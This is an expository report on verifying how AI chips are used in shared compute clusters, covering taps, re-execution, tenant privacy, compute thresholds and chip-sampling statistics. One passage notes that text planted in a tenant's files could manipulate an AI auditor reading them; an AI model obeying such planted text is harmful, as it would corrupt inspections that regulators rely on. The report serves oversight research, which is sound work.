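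Encryption also makes a shared cluster harder to inspect. If a tenant's keys exist only inside a TEE, the operator cannot decrypt the recorded traffic, even at an inspector's request, so the tenant would have to keep its own records. Attestation and taps can therefore interfere with each other unless the tenant cooperates with both.

### Re-execution

The most intrusive method is to rerun a recorded job on its original inputs and compare the two results. They often differ slightly even when everyone is honest. A chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel and rounds as it goes, so a different order of addition gives a slightly different total.

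Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) argues that a tenant can make its results repeatable without slowing its chips down if it records what determines the rounding: the type of chip, the exact weights, the way the model was divided among chips, the software versions, and the batch size (how many requests the chips handled together at each step). Only the batch size changes while the system is running. An inspector can then reproduce the original order of the arithmetic on ordinary processors. The rounding errors also help the inspector, because they are a signature of the hardware and software that produced them.

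*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, so far reports an exact reproduction of Qwen3 4B, a small open model, in one common software package. Cankaya has not yet optimised the emulator for speed. He estimates that tens to hundreds of processors running continuously could check enough samples to catch an operator that misreports a given percentage of its work, however large its total output. Commercial tenants' work is harder to reproduce because they often update their software and use libraries whose code they cannot see, and a single unpredictable component is enough to prevent an exact match.

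Customers, as well as inspectors, can use re-execution. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a provider to adapt a proprietary model they are not allowed to see. AFTUNE divides the model into blocks of layers, records the numbers that pass between the blocks, and gives the customer fingerprints of those numbers. The customer chooses which blocks and training steps to check. A TEE first confirms that the stored numbers match the fingerprints, then repeats the chosen part of the calculation.

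Whole training runs are much further from being verifiable. In one family of proposals, the developer saves snapshots of the model at intervals so that an inspector can replay the training between two of them. Ansari rates these proposals as needing research. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that regulators currently rely on developers' own reports of training compute because no technical way to verify training exists. They argue for zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data in it.

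Such proofs have so far been slow to generate, which is why other analysts had judged them impractical at this scale. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM that needed 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. He thinks inspectors could accept such speeds for inference if they requested proofs for only a small random sample. He treats the method as a fallback until it matures.

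### Six layers of verification

Since each of these methods can fail, Baker and colleagues propose combining them in six layers: security features inside the chips, network taps, sensors paired with re-execution, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. Each layer, if complete, should be able to verify compliance by itself. A cheat would then have to defeat all six, and the layers should not share the same weaknesses.

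They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, and concluded that states could eventually build all six layers. But they judged that the first three could probably be circumvented until research and infrastructure had advanced substantially. The three layers that rely on people need less preparation, but it is uncertain how well they would work.

That was in 2025, and work in 2026 has added measurements from a real chip, an exact re-run of a small model and a detailed design for a gateway. These fill some of the gaps on Baker and colleagues' list, but the list also calls for pilot programmes and for outside teams to attack the finished systems. One researcher has made a start on such attacks by planting hidden training in recordings to test a detector, but an opponent with money and time would be a harder test. The finding about the first three layers therefore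 still holds against the opponent Baker and colleagues had in mind, a state determined to hide the use of thousands of chips for months. A regulator dealing with an ordinary commercial tenant needs less, because invoices, attestation and a few interviews might be enough to deter a company that has customers to lose.

The layers are also less independent in a shared cluster than they appear in the scheme. Taps and sensors both need the operator's permission and space in its halls, so an operator that refuses the inspectors' equipment weakens two layers at once. Re-execution needs the tenant's code.

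### From captured traffic to an agreed result

Cankaya's draft combines several of these methods into one system. He calls the inspected side the prover and the inspecting side the verifier, and assumes the hardest case, where they are rival states with excellent hackers. Following a single request from one of B's customers shows how the parts would fit together.

The request enters the cluster through a tap, in a stream of bytes that also carries file transfers, administrators' sessions and possibly other tenants' traffic. The tap does not distinguish the request from the other data. To form the commitment, it calculates a fingerprint for each group of data packets. It sends each fingerprint to both sides over a split fibre, as in the gateway design, and both sides record the time.

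The data themselves stay in the building. Based on Cankaya's traffic figures, B's 25,000 chips would generate about 800 terabytes a day, although most of this is repetitive formatting that should compress well. The prover also writes a manifest, a list of claims about which fingerprints belong to which request or file.

Days or months later, the verifier picks fingerprints at random and sends them through a one-way link to a closed set of computers inside the same facility. The prover has to supply the matching data.

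The closed environment contains at least three small groups of computers with different suppliers and software. The prover, the verifier and a third party each trust a different one. Each group rebuilds the request from the raw data, checks it against the fingerprint and runs the job again. Because the heavy calculation may need ordinary GPUs that nobody fully trusts, a simple, secure computer gives the GPU the inputs but withholds the recorded answer, so the GPU cannot produce a match without doing the work. Screening software then checks whether the job follows the rules, for instance whether the model is on an approved list.

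The three groups compare their verdicts before any information leaves. If they agree that the job followed the rules, the verifier learns only that the fingerprints it asked about passed. If they agree that the job broke a rule, the verifier can receive the fingerprints of the suspicious data, but not the data itself.

A prover that cannot produce data matching a fingerprint has failed the check. If the second run gives a different result, somebody may have recorded false settings, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. Cankaya gives the example of a cosmic ray flipping one bit in a chip's memory. If the three groups disagree, no output is released and an investigation starts. He wants both sides to agree in advance on how to tell a fault from deception. Otherwise a cheat could blame every anomaly on the equipment, and an overeager verifier could wreck the agreement with false accusations.

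No one has built the full system. Cankaya published the draft to invite corrections, and his open questions include how to install and power the taps securely and how much of the outgoing traffic can be fully explained from what went in. The evidence for the system also comes from a small group. Cankaya wrote or co-wrote the tap estimates, the gateway design and the re-execution study, and Mauricio Baker contributed substantially to the tap estimates. Agreement among these works is therefore weaker support than agreement among separate teams would be.

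The draft treats the prover as a single party, but a shared cluster has no single prover. The operator controls the cables, but tenant B may hold the only readable copy of its own traffic. If B loses a file, the operator could fail a check through no fault of its own, so their contract would have to state who keeps what and for how long. For inference, the monitored unit can be as small as a few hundred chips, so an operator could set the boundaries to give each unit only one tenant, although in the pool of small users that tenant would change from hour to hour. Keeping one tenant's data out of a check on another is a separate problem.

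### Telling training from permitted use

A successful re-run shows that a certain program, given certain inputs, produces the recorded output. A re-run can succeed whether the program was performing a step of forbidden training or answering a customer, so the inspector still has to decide what the program was doing.

An approved list makes this easy. If B has registered its models and the code that runs them, the closed environment only has to check for a match, though B then needs approval for every new version. Without a list, somebody has to analyse unfamiliar code, and no general procedure can correctly determine what every possible program does. Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, a model spends much of its time answering questions, and the developer uses the graded answers to improve it. Producing each answer looks like inference,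 and whether it was part of training depends on how the answer is used afterwards.

In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose checking the structure of the work instead of its purpose. Each answer to a customer depends on a fixed model and one request, so an inspector can divide a day of inference into many pieces, each with a small input, a small output and limited calculation. Reuter and colleagues call this property compartmentalization and argue that frontier training necessarily lacks it, because each step builds on a model that all the earlier steps have changed.

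Training requires far more data than answering a request. A very long request might contain a million tokens, or about 4 megabytes of text. Training on a trillion tokens takes a million times as much input. Even a single training step needs the current state of the model, which is 2 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, or about half a million times the size of the request. An inspector could therefore set the limits far above any normal request and still far below what training needs.

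Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre could not pass their checks while carrying out a frontier training run, even with training methods designed to pass them, and that the checks would not require developers to reveal confidential information. Their argument is theoretical and depends on the claim that no future training method will split into small, independent pieces. But developers already have commercial reasons to look for methods that need less communication.

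Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* turns the idea into a network design that does not require re-execution. The company proposes small pods with capped outside traffic, much like those Scher and Thiergart suggest, and a router that sends each request to a random pod. The random routing makes it harder to spread one training job over many pods. Inspectors would need to check the router and the traffic limits, but not to read any traffic.

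Either approach would suit tenant B, which has declared only inference. If tenant A is training a model, its 60,000 chips would fail such a test by design, so the inspectors would have to test only B's chips and verify the boundary between the two tenants. The test also would not detect smaller training jobs or the use of a permitted model for a prohibited purpose.

For that last problem, inspectors would need to know what the answers contained. Cankaya suggests letting AI systems read the data inside the closed environment. He cites a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI auditor reads private files and may return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". In another demonstration, by Hausenloy and Li, a version of Anthropic's Claude classified jobs as training or inference from readings such as power, memory use and temperature. Text in a tenant's files could manipulate an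 AI auditor that reads them, and so influence the tenant's own inspection. Cankaya lists resistance to such manipulation as an open research question.

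## Inspecting one tenant without exposing the others

Suppose inspectors want to confirm that tenant B uses its 25,000 chips only for inference. They may examine a switch log that also lists tenant A's connections and a storage system that also holds tenant C's datasets, and interview an engineer who has repaired servers for all three. A and C may be B's competitors, and nobody has accused them of anything. Either could lose out if B learned confidential details about it from the inspection, such as how many chips A added in March or how often A's training run crashed.

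Such leaks can happen without bad faith. An inspector may photograph a rack with A's labels on it, or copy a whole log because nobody has sorted it by customer. Totals can also reveal confidential information. If an inspection report states how many chip-hours the whole site used in a month, each tenant can subtract its own share to find what the others used. At a site with two tenants, this reveals the rival's exact figure.

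### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, studied the same conflict in arms control between states. Monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating (the transparency requirement) without revealing information that gives the monitoring side too great a military advantage (the security requirement). If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the two sides keep arming, even though an agreement would leave both better off.

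In this model, a state that arms in secret succeeds in a given period with probability λ, and its success becomes public at once. If it does not succeed, monitoring reveals the attempt with probability τ. The chance of exposure is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ). If λ is 0.1, raising τ from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the chance of exposure from 28% to 82%. The state complies if this chance, multiplied by its loss if the deal collapses, exceeds its expected gain from cheating. But letting inspectors in may also weaken the state in any later conflict, and more monitoring can make this worse.

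In the two-state model, the state that opens itself to monitoring bears the risk from an increase in τ. In a shared cluster, inspecting tenant B through shared equipment also puts tenant A at risk, although A may gain nothing from the result. B might even welcome an inspection that exposes A, so B's consent is not enough.

The 1987 missile treaty shows one way to solve this problem. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would learn too much. It later asked for access to a single production facility, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type and revealed no technical details of the others. Both sides knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Coe and Vaynman argue that the arrangement nevertheless gave enough transparency, at a much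 lower risk. The equivalent for B would be an instrument that checks one fact about its chips and records nothing about A's.

Another remedy is a third party that sees everything and reports only whether the inspected side complied. In principle this removes the trade-off, but both sides have to trust the third party to be impartial and to keep what it sees secret. The United States, for example, reportedly infiltrated UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq's weapons programmes. A regulator inspecting a commercial cluster is such a third party, so A will want to know who else can read the regulator's files.

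The theory fits rival states better than companies, because a company can sue over a leaked secret and claim damages. The trade-off should therefore be milder for business records, but it remains severe for the AI model, since no court can recall every copy of a stolen file.

### Managed access

Under managed access, inspectors enter a site, but the inspected side may shield secrets unrelated to the inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the rules for this in a challenge inspection, which a member state can request when it suspects another of a violation. At the first briefing, the inspected state names the equipment, documents and areas it considers sensitive and unrelated. It may then remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or restrict chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. It may also have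 the inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random to inspect and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to some areas.

If the inspected state covers an object, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the object has no connection with the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of the cover or letting inspectors look in from the doorway. Inspectors should start with the least intrusive procedure, record nothing that is clearly unrelated, and keep no material that proves irrelevant. No citizen of the accusing or the accused state may join the inspection team.

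Most of these rules would work in a shared cluster. The operator could cover the screens and labels in A's cage and let inspectors look in from the door to check that no cable runs to B's cage. The inspectors could pick 50 of B's servers at random. They could also compare fingerprints of B's models with an approved list, which would reveal only whether each one matched, much as the restricted chemical test does. Similar to the ban on interested nationals, a rule could exclude anyone who works or recently worked for A or C.

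Logging off the computers is the exception, because a cluster's computers hold most of the evidence. In a chemical plant, much of the evidence is in the pipes, and the screens may show unrelated secrets. If B logs off, it should have to offer another way to answer the inspectors' question, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires of a state that gives less than full access. For instance, B could let inspectors choose recorded jobs to re-run in a closed environment.

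No member state had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, so no one had tested these rules in a real dispute. Practical experience comes from routine visits to chemical plants. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention makes the officers who escort inspectors responsible for protecting the plant's confidential information. In a shared cluster, an escort employed by the operator may not know what A considers secret, so A should be able to send its own escort into shared rooms.

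### Separate records and separate inspectors

The operator can prevent many leaks by keeping each tenant's records separate from the start. Switches and schedulers would label each entry with the tenant's identity as they write it, and the operator would keep one file per tenant, with a separate commitment for each. B's inspectors would then receive only B's file.

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026), auditors confirm that the provider limits access to logs, records who has read which customer's data, and gives operations staff standing access to customers' logs only with approval and a need for it. They also check that isolation between tenants does not disturb the common clock, which inspectors need if they later have to combine two files to find out who was using a server at a certain minute.

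Some entries, such as a warning about an overloaded link, concern several tenants at once and can't be sorted by tenant, so somebody has to read them unsorted. A dishonest operator could also put tenant B's incriminating entries in tenant A's file, where B's inspectors would never look. To detect this, one person has to see enough of every file to check that the hours across all the files add up to the cluster's total.

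Inspectors cleared for only one tenant don't learn its rivals' secrets, so they can't leak or sell them. The hypothetical cluster would need four such teams, one each for A, B, C and the pool, and every team would have to learn the same building and network. No team could notice that a job on A's chips continued on B's. A coordinator could look for such links using only totals and a few identifiers from each team, but would then hold a summary of the whole cluster that competitors would want to see.

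### Closed rooms and agreed answers

Confidential data can stay in a closed analysis room, like the closed environment that Cankaya proposes for re-execution. Harack and colleagues would use a data centre that both rival states have verified, and Baker and colleagues would use small "trusted clusters". Rerunning one in a thousand of B's jobs would occupy about 25 chips if the reruns were as fast as the originals. The guards, duplicate suppliers and equipment checks would probably cost more than the chips. If A's data enters the same room a week later, somebody also has to check that nothing of B's remains there.

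Baker and colleagues borrow a cheaper arrangement from nuclear inspection. Inspectors read the logs of monitoring devices on site while the owner's staff watch, and the owner may examine a random sample of the devices for hidden functions. This suits meter readings and switch logs but is less suitable for source code, because an inspector could remember an important idea after reading it once.

The parties can also agree in advance to release only certain answers, such as "complied", "did not comply" and "could not determine". Even yes-or-no answers reveal a lot if inspectors can keep asking questions. With fifteen well-chosen questions of the form "does B use more than this many chips for training?", inspectors could find exactly how many of 25,000 chips B uses for training, since each answer halves the range. The agreement therefore has to fix the number of questions as well as their wording.

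A narrow answer such as "did not comply" is harder to challenge, because B needs to know which job failed and why before it can correct an error or appeal. A second, confidential report to B alone would solve this, provided it contained nothing about A. Inspectors might also find a serious danger that no agreed question covers, so the parties need to agree in advance on a procedure for handling it.

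### Terms to settle before the first visit

Financial regulation already deals with customers who want to audit a shared provider. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers technology companies that banks and insurers depend on. For important services, the contract must give the customer and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. The regulation's text, reproduced in Advisera's *Article 30*, adds a right to agree on "alternative assurance levels" if other clients' rights are affected.

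How the two rights fit together is not entirely clear. In August 2023 somebody asked EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, whether a contract that grants the first right without limits also needs the second, and EIOPA (2023) lists the question as rejected. Guidance from the European Banking Authority is more concrete. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it lets a bank agree on another way to get similar assurance if an audit technique could create a risk for another client's environment. A simulated attack on a switch that A and B share could create such a risk.

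The table applies these ideas to the hypothetical cluster. The operator has to put the terms into every tenant's contract, because B's promise can't bind A.

| Term | What the contracts have to say | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Which rooms inspectors may enter, with permission from the landowner, building owner and operator | A landlord or neighbouring tenant can block the visit |
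| Disclosure | Which facts the operator may give inspectors about each tenant | The operator must breach one contract to honour another |
| Substitutes | What a tenant must offer if it restricts access | Any secret becomes a reason to refuse |
| Records | Who keeps which logs and decryption keys, and for how long | The evidence has gone, or nobody can read it |
| Results | The permitted questions and answers, who receives them, and how to appeal | Reports reveal too much or are impossible to contest |
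| Handling | Conflicts of interest, copying, deletion and liability for leaks | The injured tenant has no claim against anyone |
| Interruption | Who may stop which jobs, with what warning and at whose cost | An inspection of B turns into a dispute with A |

DORA inspectors must carry a written authorisation that states the subject and purpose of the inspection. A's guards could use a similar document on the day to check which doors to open. The contracts also need a rule for tenants that join later.

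### Testing isolation

An audit of isolation begins with documents and settings. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to verify that a provider has separated its tenants' networks and systems, that access rights match the separation, and that monitoring can detect when someone crosses it. Auditors also review evidence that the provider tests the boundaries regularly and has a plan for when one fails, so much of their work is checking tests that others have run.

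Inspectors can test more directly with two dummy accounts. The operator places the accounts on the same kinds of servers and switches that A and B use. Testers put marked files in one account and try to reach them from the other through the network, the storage, the scheduler and the management tools. The operator then transfers a server from one account to the other, and the testers search its memory and disks for the marked data. This puts no real tenant's work at risk, but the result applies only to the common design, so inspectors still have to compare A's and B's actual settings with it.

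Isolation has failed in real AI services. In 2024 the security company Wiz reported a flaw at Replicate, a service that runs AI models for many customers on shared servers. Wiz's researchers uploaded a model containing hostile code and used it to reach a queue shared by many customers, where an attacker could have read or altered other customers' requests and results. Replicate then fixed the flaw, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. This case applies more to the pool of small users than to tenants with reserved servers, although large tenants may also share storage or management systems.

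An operator's certificate doesn't prove isolation for each tenant, partly because auditors test samples. The hypothetical cluster could have 1,003 tenants, counting a thousand projects in the pool, or about 500,000 pairs of tenants. If one project had a faulty setting and the auditors sampled 50 projects at random, they would have a 5% chance of picking the faulty one. The operator may also have given A a special link that isn't in the standard design.

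Tenants can undermine isolation themselves. Even if the operator separates the storage correctly, B may leave a folder open to anyone with the address. The certificate also covers only the period the auditors examined. Before relying on it, an inspector of B should find out whether the audit covered B's type of service and location, then check B's own settings and any exceptions made for B.

### Four accounts and one total

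Keeping tenants' evidence apart has a drawback that their contracts cannot remove. Suppose tenant C's 10,000 chips belong to one of four accounts of the same size, and the other three accounts are with different operators. Each runs for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip. One account performs:

10,000 chips × 7,776,000 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

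The four accounts together perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Each account is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so auditors applying that rule would examine all four. The United States set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ in Executive Order 14110 of 2023. Each account is below a third of that threshold, but their total exceeds it. Four auditors, each examining complete and accurate records for one account, could all correctly report that their account was below the limit.

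A lower threshold only raises the number of accounts a cheat needs. Fifty accounts with 800 chips each could do the same work, each performing about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the EU's threshold.

The accounts can also take turns. The first trains a model for 90 days, saves it and passes the file to the second. After 360 days the total is again 1.2 × 10²⁶, although no more than 10,000 chips have been in use at any time. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that developers can train one model across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. If that assumption is wrong, splitting a job among four sites at once will be less attractive. Taking turns would still work, because it needs only three file transfers.

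Four subsidiaries of one company may be training four unrelated systems, each within the rules, so their combined computing total does not prove that they are training one model together. Inspectors would have to look for a link, such as shared engineers, heavy traffic between the sites, or a model that leaves one account and enters another. Comparing fingerprints of the model files could reveal such a transfer, but a cheat could defeat this check by changing a single number in the file.

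### Identity checks and their privacy costs

Somebody has to know that the four accounts have the same owner before adding up their chip-hours. Heim and colleagues argue that computing providers should secure their own infrastructure and also act as record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. As record keepers, the four operators could each establish who ultimately controls an account and report that owner's chip-hours to one regulator, which would add them up. The operators would not need to see one another's customer lists. Heim and colleagues gave Executive Order 14110 as an example of how such record keeping might begin, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

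The regulator would then hold a register showing which companies rent how much computing, and from whom. That could reveal a planned model months before its release. Individuals may have to hand over passports and addresses for the checks, and thieves could later steal them. Replacing company names with simple fingerprints gives little protection, since anyone could calculate the fingerprint of every company in a public register and look for matches. Using a secret key to calculate the fingerprints prevents that, but whoever holds the key can still identify everyone.

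A minimum size for reporting protects small users. If operators reported only accounts that used more than 100,000 chip-hours in a month, or about 139 chips running continuously, at most 36 accounts in the 5,000-chip pool could qualify. Hundreds of research projects would stay out of the register. A cheat would need at least 288 accounts for three months to keep the 1.2 × 10²⁶ run below that threshold. Opening that many under convincing false identities would be much harder than opening four, but operators would still need some basic identity check on small customers to notice the scheme.

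### Accounting for the hours

Compute accounting approaches the problem from the other side, by asking whether the declared work explains all the hours the chips were active. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do it. The simplest assumes that the tenant works efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that does useful work. Tenant C used 21.6 million chip-hours in the 90 days. If its chips have a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and C reached 40% of it, C would truthfully declare 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector who assumes 50%, which developers commonly achieve in training, would conclude that the work needed only 17.3 million chip-hours. The unexplained 4.3 million equal 2,000 chips running for the whole period, even though C has hidden nothing.

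Baker and colleagues suggest using a realistic estimate of the best achievable utilisation and helping honest parties to reach it. But in a shared cluster, the engineers best placed to help C may work for an operator that competes with it. If inspectors instead lower their assumption to 40% to accommodate C, another tenant that secretly reaches 50% could hide a fifth of its hours.

The second method estimates the number of operations from the chips' power draw. The relationship between the two varies with the type of work, the temperature and the cooling equipment. Chips training a model also repeat some calculations instead of fetching the stored results, so the hardware performs more operations than the declaration includes. The rules could cap the ratio of performed to declared operations, but this would reduce efficiency somewhat. The third method accepts only chip-hours in which power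 draw or data traffic matches the pattern expected of the declared job.

All three methods carry privacy risks. The first needs a trustworthy count of the operations in C's job, which usually means examining its code in a closed environment. The other two need meters close to the chips, and fine-grained readings may show when C changed its model or training method. Inspectors can limit this exposure by leaving the readings on site and taking away only the share of hours explained. That figure covers only the chips at one site, so a regulator still needs the identity checks to add C's hours to those of the other three accounts.

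### Work that is not AI

Accounting becomes harder when chips run climate models, protein simulations or film graphics. Treating those hours as unexplained would penalise tenants for work that the rules do not aim to cover. Baker and colleagues list several options. The tenant could move the job to ordinary processors, or do the same task with a neural network so that inspectors can check it as AI work. Inspectors could instead develop a check for that particular program, or classify it as non-AI from its code, its data traffic or the design of the cluster. If the work is not sensitive, they can look at it directly.

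Looking at the work directly is probably least burdensome for a publicly funded climate project that plans to publish its code anyway. A drug company simulating an undisclosed molecule would need a closed environment. Ordinary processors may be too slow for either simulation, and rewriting a well-tested simulation as a neural network could change its results.

Inspectors may not need to ask the question if the pool is small enough. At the rate used above, all 5,000 chips in the pool would have to run continuously for about 579 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. If that were the threshold, inspectors could leave most of the pool's scientific projects alone and focus on checking that none of them belongs to a larger group of accounts. The same chips would reach the EU's threshold in only 58 days, so inspectors applying it would have to look more closely.

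### When part of the cluster stops

When inspectors freeze evidence or a regulator orders a tenant to stop, the effect on other tenants depends on what they share. If B has its own hall, the operator can shut that hall down while A continues. If B's records are on a storage system that A also uses, sealing that system stops both tenants. DORA lets inspectors seal premises, books and records, but only for the period and to the extent that the inspection requires. Taking a copy of B's records, with a cryptographic hash that both sides have checked, would usually do less harm than sealing shared equipment.

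An unnecessary stop is expensive. Google's fee to SpaceX of $920 million a month is roughly $11.60 per chip-hour. At that price, one idle day on A's 60,000 chips would waste about $17 million. A would also lose any training progress since its last save. The operator can avoid some of this loss by warning tenants to save first. In a pool with Isambard-AI's 24-hour limit on jobs, it can stop accepting new work on the affected nodes and wait a day for them to empty. But a warning also gives a guilty tenant time to delete evidence, so inspectors should secure the logs before the operator sends it.

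Under DORA, financial authorities can, as a last resort, require banks to suspend their use of a provider that has not dealt with serious risks. They must consider how severe and deliberate the failing is and whether a suspension would endanger the bank's operations, then give the bank time to carry out its exit plan. This procedure protects customers from a faulty provider, but in an AI cluster the fault may lie with a single tenant, such as B. An order could then apply to B's account alone. B's customers, such as a hospital that depends on its model, would still suffer, and they need time to find a replacement unless the danger is immediate.

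The Cloud Security Alliance expects providers to publish acceptable-use rules that provide for suspension or termination after violations, and to have a procedure for investigating cases and notifying those concerned. An operator that competes with its tenant could abuse the power to suspend or terminate service. Baker and colleagues propose requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action taken through verification equipment. In the hypothetical cluster, the regulator and an independent reviewer could both have to sign before the operator cut off B. There could also be a faster procedure for emergencies, and compensation for any neighbouring tenant that had to stop as well.

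## How much of a cluster can be covered

An order to cut off tenant B would have to rest on evidence, and B could reasonably ask how much of its work the inspectors had examined. An answer of "90%" could mean the share of accelerators that inspectors check (coverage of chips), the share of recorded jobs that they verify (coverage of workloads), the share of hours for which they have evidence (coverage of time), or the share of relevant facilities, in a country or in the world, that they can reach (coverage of sites).

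Coverage can be high in one respect and low in another. Inspectors who read every serial number in the hypothetical cluster on one day a year cover all 100,000 chips but only 0.3% of the year. A power meter on B's rows can cover every hour without verifying any workload.

Gaps in monitoring matter more when they are continuous. Suppose the instruments on B's rows fail for 2% of a year, or about 175 hours. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, would take B's 25,000 chips about 278 hours. B could complete more than half of that run in one continuous gap. If the failures instead last an hour each and come at random, B would have to stop and restart a hidden run 175 times without knowing when the next gap would begin.

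### Sampling the chips

Inspectors can learn a lot about 100,000 chips by checking a few hundred. Let N be the number of chips, d the number that are missing or altered, and n the number that inspectors check at random. Each altered chip has a chance of n/N of falling in the sample and a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping. The chance that all d escape is therefore about (1 − n/N)^d. If inspectors accept a chance b of missing all of them, they set this expression equal to b and solve for n:

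n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

Nuclear safeguards inspectors use this formula to plan their samples. It gives a slightly larger sample than necessary, because each altered chip left out of the sample makes the others more likely to be in it. The table applies the formula to the hypothetical cluster with b = 0.05, which gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. The last column assumes 400 trillion useful operations per second per chip.

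| Altered chips | Checks needed | Hours of work at one check a minute | Time these chips alone would need for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 300 | 5 | 289 days |
| 100 | about 2,950 | 49 | 8 years |
| 10 | about 25,900 | 430 | 79 years |

Inspectors should therefore decide what size of violation matters before they choose a sample. Spending 430 hours to find ten chips makes little sense if they are worried about a large training run, unless those chips could be used with many others elsewhere. It might make sense if they are worried about a device that copies tenant A's data from inside a server, since even one could do serious harm.

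The required sample depends mostly on the share of chips affected and very little on the size of the cluster. To find a violation that affects 1% of tenant C's 10,000 chips, inspectors need 295 checks, almost as many as for 1% of the whole cluster. If they want separate findings for A, B, C and the pool of small users, they need about 1,180 checks in total, about four times as many as for a single finding covering the whole site.

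Inspectors who check 300 chips in a cluster with 1,000 altered chips would find nothing wrong only 5% of the time. A clean sample does not show that the cluster is 95% likely to be in order, because that also depends on how likely a violation was before the inspection, which is a separate judgement.

### Failed checks and biased samples

The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise an altered chip when they check it. If they do so only with probability q, their chance of finding any particular altered chip falls to qn/N, and the sample has to grow:

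n = N(1 − b^(1/d)) / q

With q = 0.5, inspectors need twice as many checks, so finding a violation involving 1,000 chips takes about 600. For small violations, extra checks may not make up for a low q. If ten chips are altered and q is 0.25, the formula gives about 103,500 checks, but the cluster has only 100,000 chips. Even if inspectors checked every chip once, they would miss all ten altered chips about 5.6% of the time.

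This calculation assumes that checks fail independently of one another. But a cheat may have a counterfeit label that no inspector can recognise, and then every check would fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance of that. A sample of 300 would then have a 14.5% chance of missing 1,000 altered chips (10% plus 5% of the remaining 90%). No sample size could bring that chance below 10%.

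A sample that isn't random can fail just as badly. Inspectors might save time by picking 38 servers at random and reading all eight chips in each, which gives them 304 serial numbers. But a cheat could replace 1,000 chips by swapping 125 whole servers. The chance that 38 random servers out of 12,500 include at least one of the 125 is about 32%, far short of the intended 95%. To reach 95%, inspectors would have to open about 296 servers, though they would need to read only one chip in each.

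Access limits also bias the sample. If tenant A keeps its hall closed, checking 300 of the other 40,000 chips supports no conclusion about A's 60,000. The operator should hand over its inventory before anyone draws the sample, because if it knows in advance which locations will be checked, it can put genuine chips there.

Chips that the operator left out of the inventory cannot appear in a sample drawn from it. Inspectors therefore also need to pick random rack positions on the floor and check whether the inventory lists the chips they find there.

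### The origin of chip sampling

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) introduced the proposal to police AI training by sampling chips. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Shavit wanted inspectors to be able to tell whether a sampled chip had been used in a forbidden training run weeks earlier, which a serial number cannot show. Firmware on each chip would save, at random moments, a fingerprint of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of its training data, settings and intermediate results, and would have to demonstrate that the recorded training produces a model matching the fingerprints. Inspectors would need to sample only one chip from a forbidden run to detect it.

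In the notation used above, the number of chips s that inspectors must sample in each monitoring period of M days is:

s ≥ [ln b / ln(1 − (H/(aTN)) × (1 − e^(−rM)))] × M/T

H is the threshold in operations, a is the number of operations one chip performs in a day, and T is the length of the run in days. The run therefore needs H/(aT) chips, and dividing by N gives their share of the total. The factor with e corresponds to q and is the chance that a chip saves at least one copy during the period, if it saves r copies a day on average. With one copy every ten days and a thirty-day period, this chance is 95%.

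Shavit calculated how many samples a year are needed for a 90% chance of detecting a run within 30 days if the owner has 100,000 H100 chips, the same number as in the hypothetical cluster. A run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, almost exactly the EU's threshold, requires 771 samples a year, or about 64 a month. A run about thirty times smaller, the size of the one that produced OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, requires 24,300 a year.

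These figures rest on two simplifications. The first understates the sample inspectors need. A copy saved before a run crosses the threshold is not evidence of a violation, so the guarantee applies only to runs that reach at least twice the threshold. Inspectors who want to catch a run earlier have to halve H and take a larger sample. The second overstates the sample, because Shavit assumes that a cheat uses every chip at its full rated speed. At 40% of that speed, a run of the same length would need two and a half times as many chips and be easier to catch.

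The design still includes physical checks because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can eventually defeat its electronic safeguards. Shavit expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector can find. The owner could also remove the storage from the selected servers and send the servers to a neutral site. In a shared cluster, this would keep B's inspectors out of A's hall, but a tenant would lose the use of each server while it was away.

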